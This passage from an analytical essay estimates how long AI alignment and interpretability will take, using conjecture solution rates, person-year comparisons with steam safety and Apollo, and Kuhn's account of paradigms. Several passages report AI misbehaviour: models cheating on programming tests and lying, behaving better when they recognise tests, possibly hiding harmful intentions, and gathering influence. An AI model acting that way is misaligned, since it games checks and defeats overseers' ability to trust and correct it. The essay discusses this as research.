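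Work done is probably a less reliable measure of difficulty when a field grows that fast. Mathematical effort takes 35 years to double, and in that time mathematicians also get better computers, new ideas from neighbouring fields and a generation of students trained in the latest methods. A field that doubles in less than four years gets much less of this per doubling, and many of its researchers are beginners. Some of its work also has to be done in sequence, however many people are available.

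The effort reading also fits poorly with alignment still being unsolved. With α = 0.5, alignment had only a 14% chance of remaining unsolved as the work done grew from 100 to 5,000 person-years, which is between five and six doublings. If the field has grown by 21% a year, that took about 20 years, and alignment had an 82% chance of remaining unsolved over that period under the calendar reading. A forecaster who began by thinking the two readings equally likely should now put about 85% on the calendar reading. Weighting the two forecasts this way gives about a 17% chance of a solution in the next ten years.

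The calendar reading can't be literally true either, because it implies that alignment would have the same chance of being solved if every researcher left the field, and that hiring thousands more would make no difference. The rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines suggests that extra effort can save years, at least when the basic science already exists.

A compromise is to count earlier work in related fields as part of the total, as the conversion for conjectures does. Suppose, for illustration, that earlier research in machine learning and other subjects contributed as much to alignment as 50,000 person-years of alignment research would have. Adding the 5,000 person-years of actual alignment research brings the total to 55,000. Ten more years of 21% annual growth in alignment research would raise it to about 84,000, and with α = 0.5 the chance of a solution in that time would be 19%. This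 method also explains why the first 5,000 person-years didn't solve the problem, since they added only a tenth to the earlier work. But nobody knows how much earlier work to count, and that number affects the answer as much as α does.

Better evidence would have to come from problems whose workforces grew at different speeds. Someone could count the papers on each conjecture, as researchers have done for open problems in ageing, and check whether conjectures that suddenly attracted more attention were solved sooner. This comparison could mislead, because mathematicians often move to a problem when they see a solution is close.

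## How long do researchers think alignment and interpretability will take?

Few researchers have published a date for solving alignment, and no published forecast appears to use the conjecture data. Bergal suggested only that such data might inform a first guess, and Davidson used her figure to forecast AGI rather than alignment. The 10% and 61% chances calculated above follow from the data under different assumptions and are not anyone's forecast.

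Researchers have mostly compared alignment with past engineering feats, set targets for their own teams, or estimated the chance of disaster. The dates they give, or that follow from their numbers, range from 2027 to the late 2030s, far sooner than a half-life of 69 or 117 years would suggest.

### What Olah's scale measures

Chris Olah drew his scale of difficulty in 2023 to show how far opinions differ. Curves above the scale show how much probability different groups put on each level. Anthropic's curve is highest between the steam engine and Apollo and has a second peak near "impossible".

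If the marks stand for total effort, they are in the wrong order, because P versus NP belongs beside the steam engine and below Apollo. The 2026 essay that puts steam-engine safety at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years also estimates that mathematicians have spent 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP since 1971 and might need 6,000 to 60,000 in all. Apollo took millions of person-years.

The upper half of the scale makes more sense as a measure of what kind of difficulty a problem has. The United States could speed up Apollo by hiring engineers, because physicists already understood how rockets work. Few people can work on P versus NP, and none of them knows what new idea it needs, so money would help much less. Someone who puts alignment at the P versus NP mark would have to believe that most current research won't carry over to systems smarter than people, and that hardly anyone is looking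 for the missing idea.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* divides Olah's range into ten levels, according to which techniques would be enough for alignment. It places GPT-4 between levels 2 and 3, roughly where the best alignment methods then stood, and raises the possibility that the next model will need level 5. On this view, alignment has no completion date, because the methods have to stay ahead of each new generation of systems. A follow-up a year later, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, reports that researchers still had no consensus about the level.

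### Where researchers place alignment

In November 2025, Evan Hubinger argued that alignment could still be as hard as Apollo. He doubted that it was as hard as P versus NP, though he thought it might come close. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, he wrote, the problem lies near the easy end of the scale, and he expected them to manage it. He kept the harder levels open because, as noted earlier, he thought researchers had not yet faced the hard version of the problem. He discussed three ways in which a model might acquire bad goals:

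- Learning to predict text might produce a system with harmful goals of its own. Hubinger had lowered his probability for this from 5–10% to 1–5%, because models trained only on prediction had remained predictors as they grew.
- A model might take on a harmful character. This had already happened, but the models gave themselves away by writing out their bad intentions. More capable models might hide them.
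- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for profit, might reward a model for gathering money and influence. Hubinger worried about this most, and developers had done little of this training at the time.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso replied that alignment is much easier than Hubinger thinks. He had worked at two AI safety organisations, and according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he quit his job that December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argued that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because no single new model will be powerful enough to take over. He added that each well-aligned model can help supervise the next, which will be only slightly smarter.

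Hubinger called this the main hope, but he expected the steps between models to grow because AI capabilities improve exponentially. Another reader, who had worked on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, answered that whether the steps grow depends on how capabilities are measured. The length of the tasks that models can complete grows exponentially, while scores on the index rise roughly in a straight line. Success with one generation is good evidence about the next if the steps stay the same size, but it becomes weaker evidence each time if they grow. Nobody has shown which measure matters for supervision.

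Other readers thought Hubinger was too optimistic. One thought alignment was probably much harder than P versus NP, which at least has an approach whose creator thinks it might succeed in about a century.

The essay that warns we would "likely still die" assumes, for the sake of argument, that alignment is about as hard as building the steam engine. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot completed a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 after four years of work. According to the essay, he left out brakes, which no steam pump had needed, and allegedly drove into a wall. The developers of an AI much smarter than people might also overlook something that earlier systems never needed, and they might not survive to add it. The essay gives a 10% chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction even if alignment is easy and the methods for weaker systems carry over.

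Engineers had used safety valves for well over a century when the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded in 1865 and killed more than 1,100 people. They made steam safe largely by investigating such accidents. Some pessimists likewise believe that people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. A problem that takes no more work than the steam engine did can still be very dangerous if people can't recover from the first serious failure and try again.

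### Comparing amounts of work

The 2026 essay tries to place alignment on the scale by counting person-years. It proceeds in five steps:

1. It decides what to count. For steam engines, it includes only people who worked mainly on safety, from about 1700 until engines were reasonably safe in about 1900. Safety is hard to separate from the rest of rocketry, so there it includes all the work that led to the Moon landings, from 1903 to 1972.
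2. It takes the totals for both fields from a language model, which put rocketry at 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years.
3. It estimates the work on alignment and AI safety since 2001. Several runs of ChatGPT and Claude gave answers between 3,500 and 26,000 person-years. Research on how language models learn adds 100 to 1,200, which makes the range about 3,600 to 27,000, with a midpoint near 10,000 on a logarithmic scale.
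4. It finds the year in which each older field had done the same amount of work.
5. It judges whether alignment is further along than that field was at the time.

The table shows the fourth step.

| Person-years done | State of steam safety | State of rocketry |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | About 1870, with the outline of a solution visible and 75–88% of the work left | 1945, when V-2 rockets could fly 200 miles |
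| 10,000 | 1880–1890, close to finished | About 1950, when American teams had tested captured V-2s and were designing a better version |
| 27,000 | 1895 or later, almost finished or past it | 1954, when most experts would have called a Moon landing decades away |

The essay finds that alignment is less complete than steam safety was at a similar point, but probably more advanced than rocketry was. It concludes that alignment will take more work than steam safety and less than Apollo, unless it needs a fundamentally new idea. Its author guesses that researchers have done about 10% of the work, or 20% excluding routine checking. If the 10,000 person-years spent so far are 10% of the work, the total is 100,000. The full ranges of these estimates give a total of 18,000 to 270,000 person-years.

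The steam figures are inconsistent. Boiler inspectors make up most of the total, at 10,000 to 20,000 person-years, but the stated basis of 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years gives 22,500 to 67,500. The lower estimate would require an average of only 220 to 440 inspectors. With the higher estimate, the total for steam safety is 27,500 to 77,500 person-years.

The end date of 1900 is also early, at least for the United States. A boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers did not issue its first general code for building boilers until about ten years later.

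Both corrections weaken the conclusion that alignment is harder than steam safety. On the essay's totals, steam engineers had done 33% to 67% of their work after 10,000 person-years, so alignment, at a guessed 10% or 20%, looks far behind. On the corrected totals, they had done 13% to 36%, a range that includes the 20% guess for alignment. The two problems could take about the same amount of labour.

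The Apollo comparison is better supported. NASA and its contractors employed about 400,000 people at their peak in the mid-1960s. If a workforce rose steadily to that number and fell back over 15 years, it would do three million person-years of work, close to the 3.2 to 3.6 million in the essay. These figures cover all of NASA, and Apollo accounted for only about half of its spending in those years, but half would still be about six times the highest total for alignment.

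The early rocketry figures are probably too low. The essay counts 3,000 to 5,250 person-years for the V-2 because it includes only the German work that, by its account, benefited the American programme. The German rocket centre at Peenemünde employed thousands of people for several years, so a full count would reach 10,000 person-years during the war instead of around 1950. That would strengthen the essay's case, since rocketry would have been even less advanced after the same amount of work.

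One reader objected that a person-year of research achieves more today than in the nineteenth century, because researchers have better tools and share results faster. The essay's author replied that the 10% guess already accounts for this, since it is based mostly on progress in the past five years. That answers the objection for predictions of how much longer alignment will take, but not for the comparison with steam engineers in the 1880s. If a person-year achieves more today, alignment should be compared with a later stage of steam safety, which makes it look further behind.

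### The dates these figures imply

The essay assumes that the field keeps growing by about 20% a year. Total work would then be 2.5 times as large after five years, which would take alignment from 10% to 25% complete, or from 20% to 50%, depending on the starting estimate. If growth rose to 50% a year, total work would be four times as large, and alignment would be 40% or 80% complete. The essay doesn't project further because its author wants a solution within about five years.

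Extrapolating from the same assumptions gives a completion date, which the table shows as the number of years from early 2026.

| Share done in early 2026 | 20% growth a year | 50% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 6 |
| 10% | 13 | 8 |
| 1% | 25 | 13 |

At the current growth rate, the essay's two guesses give dates of about 2035 and 2039. Because growth is exponential, a guess that is ten times too low delays the date by only 13 years. But the last row would require a workforce at least 100 times as large as today's, which may be impossible to recruit.

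The guess could be badly wrong. A critic of Hubinger's essay thought that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had come no more than a millionth of the way to having values that would lead to the same outcomes as a person's. That estimate is about one model, not the state of the research, but someone who believes it would be unlikely to call alignment 10% complete.

The calculation also assumes that each person-year completes the same share of the problem. According to the essay, the last part of such a job usually takes longer than expected, and the records of conjectures also suggest diminishing returns. If some lines of research need a fixed amount of serial time, as Nate Soares argues, extra staff would bring the date forward by less than the table shows.

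### Why some researchers expect less work

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* found hope in how little attention alignment had received for its importance, at a time when the field had about 300 full-time technical researchers. It called aligning superhuman systems a real, unsolved problem, but a solvable one, because researchers could now experiment on increasingly advanced models instead of relying on theory. A field this small can double by adding a few hundred people. This one did double between 2022 and 2025, and it was still tiny compared with the workforce that built Apollo.

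OpenAI set the best-known target in July 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a new team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI in four years. The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, check that they could trust it, and use it to solve the rest of the problem. The deadline would fall in mid-2027, but OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 and Leike moved to Anthropic, so we can't learn much from the target about whether four years was realistic.

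Leike still favours the plan. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he writes that he has never been more optimistic. Much of his evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third scores the result. Fairly simple changes to training were enough to improve Anthropic's models considerably on these audits between May and November 2025. He thinks people need only build a trustworthy system that does alignment research as well as they do, and can then leave the alignment of superintelligence to it.

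He also reports that his team spent much of 2025 on supervising AI in tasks that have no clear right answer, but made little progress. He calls the alignment of systems that people can no longer understand an unsolved problem. A reader of the essay added that if one model, or several closely related ones, did most of the research, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and there would be no independent group to notice them.

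Leike reports that in an informal poll in late 2025, managers of alignment teams at Anthropic said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. By this rough measure, the tools were already helping as much as an 11% to 33% increase in staff would, which equals six to eighteen months of the field's recent growth.

Other optimists have given probabilities of disaster instead of dates. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He assumed no further progress in alignment research, so he seems to believe existing methods would probably be enough. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks the risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety.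 He expects many current methods to fail once models are far beyond human ability.

We can't turn these probabilities into waiting times, because a low estimate could mean that alignment needs little further work or that other precautions would prevent a disaster without it. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI at Berkeley, believes safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, which is a forecast more about companies' behaviour than about research.

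### Dates for interpretability

Researchers have given more explicit dates for interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035) it would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, like an MRI scan. He feared that it would come too late, because AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

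He was hopeful because of recent results. Researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Features are combinations of neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers had also traced some circuits, the chains of features through which a model works out an answer. In one exercise, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools.

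Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the 30 million found would be at most about 3% of them. He also expected a model to contain millions of circuits, and researchers had traced only a small number, by hand.

Amodei's bet is much more optimistic than the history of conjectures supports. He gave no probability, but if a strong bet means an 80% chance of success within ten years, it implies a rate of about 16% a year. Famous conjectures have been resolved at a rate of 0.6% to 1% a year, and even Thurston's questions were answered at less than 6% a year. A diagnostic tool can be useful long before it is complete, which is a good reason to expect a faster rate. But Amodei was also judging his own company's project from the inside, and Kahneman and Tversky found that people who do this are too optimistic.

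By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks, a goal that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes as "far out of reach". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk dated 1 December, Nanda (2025) explains that his team now chooses work it can test on current models and connect to a concrete safety goal. Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast.

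The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are tools for splitting a network's activity into features. They reproduce the activity only approximately, and the error shows no sign of disappearing. The team had predicted that detectors built from these features would work better than simpler ones on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Experiments on networks are also hard to interpret, because when researchers disable one part, other parts can compensate. The team does not rule out that full reverse-engineering could work with more time.

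However, detecting most problems may not require full understanding. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour on its existing alignment tests fell to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of activity linked to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, a crude method that worked better than sparse autoencoders.

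The result supports Amodei's goal, since interpretability exposed a problem that ordinary tests had missed. It also weakens part of Leike's case, because he cites a fall to almost zero in one kind of misbehaviour, starting with the same model. He replies that Anthropic later removed training data that had made another model, Claude Opus 4.5, more aware of tests, and that the model then also became better behaved. His best guess is that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement.

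The word "reliably" in Anthropic's goal is harder to defend. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* responds to Amodei's essay. It argues that interpretability is not a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, though its author used to think it was.

It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met its goal, because "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year, and Amodei did not define "most", "reliably" or "model problems". A forecasting site could model a more precise question on the exercise with a planted flaw. For example, outside teams could plant 100 flaws of unfamiliar kinds in a leading model, and the goal would count as met if examiners found at least 80 with few false alarms. But passing would show only that examiners can find planted flaws, which may be easier to detect than those a model develops in training and has learned to hide.

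## Is alignment the same kind of problem as a conjecture?

Only parts of alignment resemble a conjecture. Researchers have turned some parts into precise questions and answered a few, but nobody has stated the whole problem precisely enough for others to agree on when it began or what would count as solving it. The time it took to resolve past conjectures may underestimate how long alignment will take, because it leaves out the time people spent finding the right question. It may also overestimate it, because alignment may not need anything as complete as a proof.

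### Four things a conjecture has

A conjecture has a fixed statement, so Wiles could prove in 1994 what Fermat had written down in 1637. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, sums up alignment as "Make AIs well-behaved" and admits that both terms are vague. "AIs" stands for whatever systems people end up building, and "well-behaved" for whatever people want from them.

A conjecture also has a clear starting date, which alignment lacks. We could count from 2001, as earlier sections did, or from 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. If problems are solved at a constant rate, the starting date doesn't affect the chance of a solution in the next ten years. But under Laplace's rule, that chance is 28% if we count from 2001 and 13% if we count from 1960.

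Mathematicians usually agree before long on whether a proof works, but alignment researchers can look at the same model and reach very different verdicts. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger finds it a close choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median person would want. The critic mentioned earlier thought the same model had come at most a millionth of the way to having suitable values, and nobody knows of an experiment that would settle the disagreement.

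Finally, a theorem stays proved, whereas a method that aligns one AI system may fail on the next.

### Electricity before Franklin

*The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of the historian Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, describes how sciences work before they have an agreed approach. In his account, a field gets its first paradigm when someone's work is impressive enough to win followers from rival schools and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. Until then, each writer has to rebuild the field from its foundations. Researchers collect facts almost at random, and in their books they argue with other schools as much as they study nature.

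The study of electricity was in this state in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. Some thought attraction was fundamental and repulsion was a kind of mechanical rebound. They put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray discovered in 1729. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally fundamental but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

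The fluid theory led several people to try bottling electricity, and in 1745 their attempts produced the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin worked out how the jar functioned, which Kuhn considers the most effective argument for Franklin's theory. The theory never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but most researchers adopted Franklin's approach within a generation or so.

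Franklin published his theory of electricity in 1751, about 45 years after Francis Hauksbee's first major electrical experiments and 151 years after William Gilbert's book on magnetism and electricity. Either event could mark the start of the search. Optics took far longer, with no generally accepted theory of light between antiquity and the end of the seventeenth century.

### When should the clock start?

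Once electricity had a paradigm, researchers could pose something much like a conjecture. Joseph Priestley suggested in 1767 that electric force weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb confirmed it in 1785. By the rules of the conjecture studies, the wait was 18 years. It was almost 80 years counting from Hauksbee, and 185 counting from Gilbert. Earlier experimenters had tried to measure electrical attraction with pan balances but got inconsistent results. Kuhn argues that Coulomb could design a better instrument because he already knew from theory what to look for.

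MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* describes a similar progression in the study of causation. Philosophers spent centuries asking how people can learn what causes what. In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that causes can sometimes be inferred from data without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds. MIRI places the parts of "Friendly AI", an older name for aligned AI, at various stages of the same progression.

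If alignment still needs someone to find the right question, its wait has two stages. Suppose that researchers have a chance μ per year of finding the question, and afterwards a chance λ per year of answering it. The chance of an answer within t years is then

P = 1 − (μe^(−λt) − λe^(−μt)) / (μ − λ).

The table assumes that finding the question takes an average of 50 years, so μ is 0.02. A slow answer takes another 100 years on average, as with famous conjectures, and a quick one takes 10.

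| Years from now | Question already stated, slow answer | Question not yet found, slow answer | Question not yet found, quick answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 0.9% | 7% |
| 50 | 39% | 15% | 54% |
| 100 | 63% | 40% | 83% |

If researchers must first work out how to state the question clearly, that extra stage can cut the chance of a solution within ten years to a tenth, because both stages have to be finished in that time. But this slower estimate is probably too pessimistic. Famous conjectures are the questions that stayed hard after someone had stated them clearly, whereas in alignment, stating the question may be most of the work. The 50-year figure is only an illustration, and researchers may already have done part of the first stage.

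Kuhn gives another reason to be careful with evidence from mature fields. *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* argues that scientists in these fields mostly work on puzzles, which have an assured solution and rules for what counts as one. Pressing problems such as curing cancer are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution, like a jigsaw whose pieces came at random from two different boxes. Kuhn thinks mature sciences seem to advance so fast partly because scientists choose problems that only a lack of ingenuity could stop them from solving. A forecaster who uses the speed of these sciences to predict progress on alignment assumes that alignment is also a puzzle.

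### Why Shimi would not wait for a paradigm

Shimi agrees that alignment has no paradigm. In complexity theory, which studies how difficult problems are for computers to solve, a reader can classify a new paper by the type of result it contains. In alignment, he writes, readers often have to rely on the author's name. But he opposes making a single paradigm the field's goal, and considers two ways the field could try to reach one.

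Researchers could build the field around a basic concept such as agency, hoping that alignment becomes easy once people understand that concept. Shimi objects that a field's first paradigm usually can't handle the questions that later researchers consider fundamental, and that better paradigms take decades at best to arrive. Kuhn's history of optics supports his objection. Physicists followed Newton in treating light as particles, then treated it as waves from the early nineteenth century and as photons in the twentieth.

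Researchers could instead agree on definitions of "AIs" and "well-behaved" now and all work on the resulting problem. That would speed up research, but they might be working on the wrong problem.

Shimi would rather have researchers use several pairs of definitions at once, while others keep improving the definitions. Each pair gives a separate problem. For example, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, and proved that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and mistakes. One reader replied that this scheme is itself a loose paradigm, and Shimi largely agreed.

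Some of these smaller problems resemble conjectures, with clear statements and definite answers, but solving them is a poor measure of progress on alignment as a whole. A study of conjectures would count Armstrong and Mindermann's question as settled because it was disproved, even though the result mainly showed that one approach needs further assumptions.

### Is "preparadigmatic" the right word?

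Thomas Kwa, another researcher, thinks people in the field misunderstand the term. Some infer from it that researchers should spend much of their time explaining their assumptions to one another. Kwa reads Kuhn as saying that a school wins by solving problems its rivals also consider important. He suggests finding and solving problems that people as different as Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike all care about.

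The Leyden jar supports Kwa's reading, since Franklin's rivals could get a shock from it whatever they believed about electricity. Alignment researchers have something similar in the models they deliberately train to misbehave. Transformer reports that they call these "model organisms", after laboratory species such as fruit flies. But every school of electricity could test its theory on electricity itself, while schools of alignment can agree about every existing model and still disagree about systems much smarter than people, which nobody has yet been able to test.

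In an online discussion of the term, one researcher argued that alignment is better compared to complex engineering projects such as Apollo than to Kuhn's sciences. Physicists without a paradigm may disagree about what counts as an explanation, whereas alignment researchers mostly agree on what they want to build but are confused about how to build it. The researcher also expected theories of AI agents to be messy, like those in biology, so much of the work would remain after people understood the general picture. Another complaint was that Kuhn's stages have little clear support beyond the cases in his book. Kuhn himself moved from a historical to an evolutionary philosophy of science late in his career, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)*.

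The engineering comparison is reasonable for methods that developers can build and test now. It is weaker for alignment as a whole, because NASA could tell whether its astronauts had reached the Moon and come home. Alignment researchers may share a general goal, but their opposite verdicts on Claude 3 Opus suggest that they wouldn't agree on whether they had achieved it.

### Does interpretability already have a paradigm?

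Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that interpretability has had a paradigm from the start. Its researchers took their main ideas from neuroscience and earlier work on artificial neural networks, such as the idea that a network represents a concept across many neurons. They also use similar methods, such as disabling part of a network to see what changes, and accept similar findings as contributions. For example, in 2005 neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported one that responded to Donald Trump.

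Sharkey divides the field's history into waves. In the first, from about 2012, researchers showed that networks contain structures people can understand. They then found neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and by 2018 Chris Olah was stressing this difficulty. In 2022, a study of small networks showed how a network can store more features than it has neurons, and researchers soon adopted sparse autoencoders to separate them. By 2025 this second wave had problems too. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, and small autoencoders missed features that larger ones split into pieces.

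By these dates, researchers took about four years to resolve the first crisis and reached the next one about three years later. Famous conjectures take much longer to be settled, but resolving the first crisis gave the field better tools without completing its task. Sharkey proposes breaking up a network's parameters instead of its activity, but says the method does not yet work well enough on large networks to show that it solves these problems.

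*Mech interp lacks good paradigms* takes a less favourable view. It scores candidate theories out of five for evidence, generality and usefulness to later work. A mathematical description of transformers, the networks behind most language models, gets 4.5, 5 and 5. But it is too detailed to answer the questions that matter, much as a full account of an animal's chemistry would not tell us whether it has goals. The essay also imagines someone with no concept of entropy who finds a quantity that rises both when a system warms and when two gases mix, and concludes that it must represent several unrelated things.

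The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Sharkey also thinks it is unfortunate that interpretability inherited its approach from computational neuroscience, which has not made a huge amount of progress. The field most clearly lacks an agreed standard of success. Google DeepMind's team now judges its work by measurable effects on safety. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this standard favours methods that beat simpler tools, whether or not anyone understands the network better.

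Research on training looks more like Kuhn's puzzle-solving. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike lists several areas where teams can measure progress. One measure is how much of a performance gap a strong model recovers when a weaker supervisor trains it. Suppose the supervisor scores 60% on a task, and the strong model would score 80% if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model scores 75% after learning from the supervisor's answers, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap. A team can try to raise that fraction without first agreeing on what alignment is.

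Kuhn warned that a paradigm can also cut researchers off from important problems that don't fit its tools. Leike sees the same danger with systems that people can no longer understand. He writes that improving them would feel like raising a score on a test that researchers can't look at and don't fully trust.

### What would count as solved?

People who say alignment could be solved soon and people who say it may take a century may have different end points in mind. The table lists five that researchers could reasonably choose.

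| What counts as solved | How people could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Current models behave as intended | Audits and everyday use | Models may recognise tests, and later models may differ |
| A trustworthy AI does alignment research as well as people | Experts read its work | The AI still has to solve the rest |
| Methods keep up with each new generation | Repeat the checks every time | The work never ends |
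| Methods work on systems far smarter than people | No direct test beforehand | People may not understand what the systems do |
| A general theory predicts which systems are safe | Proof or scientific consensus | It could take many decades |

Leike said in 2023 that people alive today might not be able to align a system vastly smarter than themselves, but that aligning the next generation of models is a substantially easier problem. He is aiming to solve the easier one. A human-level AI researcher would also work in a field its supervisors know well, so they could follow what it was doing.

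The records of conjectures are a poor guide to goals like this because they count only complete solutions. Kepler's conjecture took 387 years to prove, but grocers were stacking oranges efficiently the whole time. By 1958, 40 years before Hales finished the proof, C. A. Rogers had proved that no arrangement could be more than about 5% denser than theirs, which was close enough for stacking oranges.

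However, a good enough solution for AI may have to be far better than a good enough way to stack oranges. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell has said that companies need to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors or asteroids. Nearly perfect methods could still fall far short of that standard.

### Can alignment stay solved?

The systems researchers want to align have changed at least twice in the past decade. In the late 2010s, the leading systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, and Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values. Developers then began training models on huge amounts of human writing. The models picked up much of that understanding from the text, which made part of the old problem much easier without anyone solving it in its original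 form.

Developers later added far more trial-and-error training, and new problems appeared. Leike recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests and that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. In 2025 he became nervous enough to write an internal memo about these problems, but he says the memo "didn't age well" because the simple fixes described earlier worked so well.

If this continues, it makes more sense to ask how much of the time the newest systems are aligned than when alignment will be solved. Suppose researchers have a chance a per year of aligning the current kind of system, and developers have a chance b per year of introducing a kind on which the old methods fail. In the long run, the newest systems are aligned for a share

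a / (a + b)

of the time. If a and b are both 20%, the share is half. If three-quarters of the new kinds can be aligned with the old methods, b falls to 5% and the share rises to 80%. Even then, once the newest systems are aligned, there is only a 61% chance that no new kind will break the methods within ten years. What matters most in this model is how well methods carry over, which has no counterpart in the records of conjectures.

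### Philosophical problems as a rival reference class

If alignment depends on open-ended questions about values and minds, philosophy may be a better reference class than mathematics. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, measures progress by how far experts converge on true answers to the questions they once considered biggest. One way he suggests of measuring agreement is

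1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is how often pairs of experts disagree and Dₑ is how often they would disagree by chance. Full agreement gives 1. For a question with two answers, random choice makes half of all pairs disagree. If 80% of experts choose the same answer, 32% of pairs disagree, and the measure is only 0.36. Convergence is the rise in agreement over time.

Chalmers draws on a 2009 survey that put 30 questions to philosophers in 99 leading departments. Only one view, that an external world exists and we can know about it, had more than 80% support. On 23 of the questions, the most popular answer had less than 60%. There was no comparable survey from 1809 or 1909, so he compares Hilbert's problems with those in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. He counts about ten of Hilbert's as clearly solved, but none of Russell's has led to general agreement.

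To estimate a rough rate, suppose Russell's book contains ten separate problems. Together they had gone unsolved for about 1,000 problem-years by the time Chalmers wrote. If each had a 0.3% chance of being solved per year, there would be only a 5% chance that none would have been solved by then, so the true rate is probably lower. That is at most half the rate for famous conjectures, and it implies that each problem has less than a 3% chance of being solved in ten years.

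The comparison is somewhat unfair to philosophy, because once people found reliable ways to answer some of its questions, those questions became part of physics, psychology or linguistics. Alignment may lose its easier parts in the same way, as people start to think of them as ordinary machine learning. Chalmers doubts that this fully explains philosophy's slow progress, since psychology, for example, has not settled how mind and body are related.

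His own explanation starts with the arguments philosophers have to use. A proof starts from axioms that mathematicians accept, and an experiment produces observations that are hard to deny. A philosophical argument for a large conclusion nearly always has a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. Forecasts about superhuman AI have the same weakness, because someone can always deny that such systems will resemble current ones. Philosophers agree more readily that a particular theory is wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result is similar progress in alignment.

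But researchers can test many claims about alignment on actual models, which makes most of the field unlike philosophy. The philosophical record matters mainly if developers have to decide what an AI should value when people disagree. In the 2009 survey, none of the three main theories of ethics had more than 26% support. An AI that follows its users' intentions within agreed limits may not need that disagreement settled, but one that makes large decisions for everyone might. Suppose a forecaster gives alignment a 10% chance of being solved within ten years if it doesn't depend on settling the disagreement, and a 3% chance if it does. A 25% chance that it does would lower the overall forecast only from 10% to about 8%.

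## Has AI made the historical rates obsolete?

For precisely stated problems, the historical rates of 0.6% to 1% a year are probably now too low to use as forecasts, though nobody yet knows what rates should replace them. In 2026, AI systems resolved eight well-known problems out of about 71 posed or popularised by one mathematician. At the old rates, fewer than one of the 71 would be resolved in a year. Whether alignment research speeds up in the same way depends largely on how much of the alignment problem people can turn into claims that a machine can check.

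### The Erdős list before and after autumn 2025

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, ranging from minor to very deep. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. The site marks each problem as open or solved, which allows a rough comparison of solution rates before and after AI systems became useful.

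During 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 problems on the site went from open to solved, or about 67 a year, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. By the end of that period, the list had grown to nearly 1,000 problems, of which roughly 620 were open. Because the list had been shorter before, an open problem had at least an 11% chance per year of changing status.

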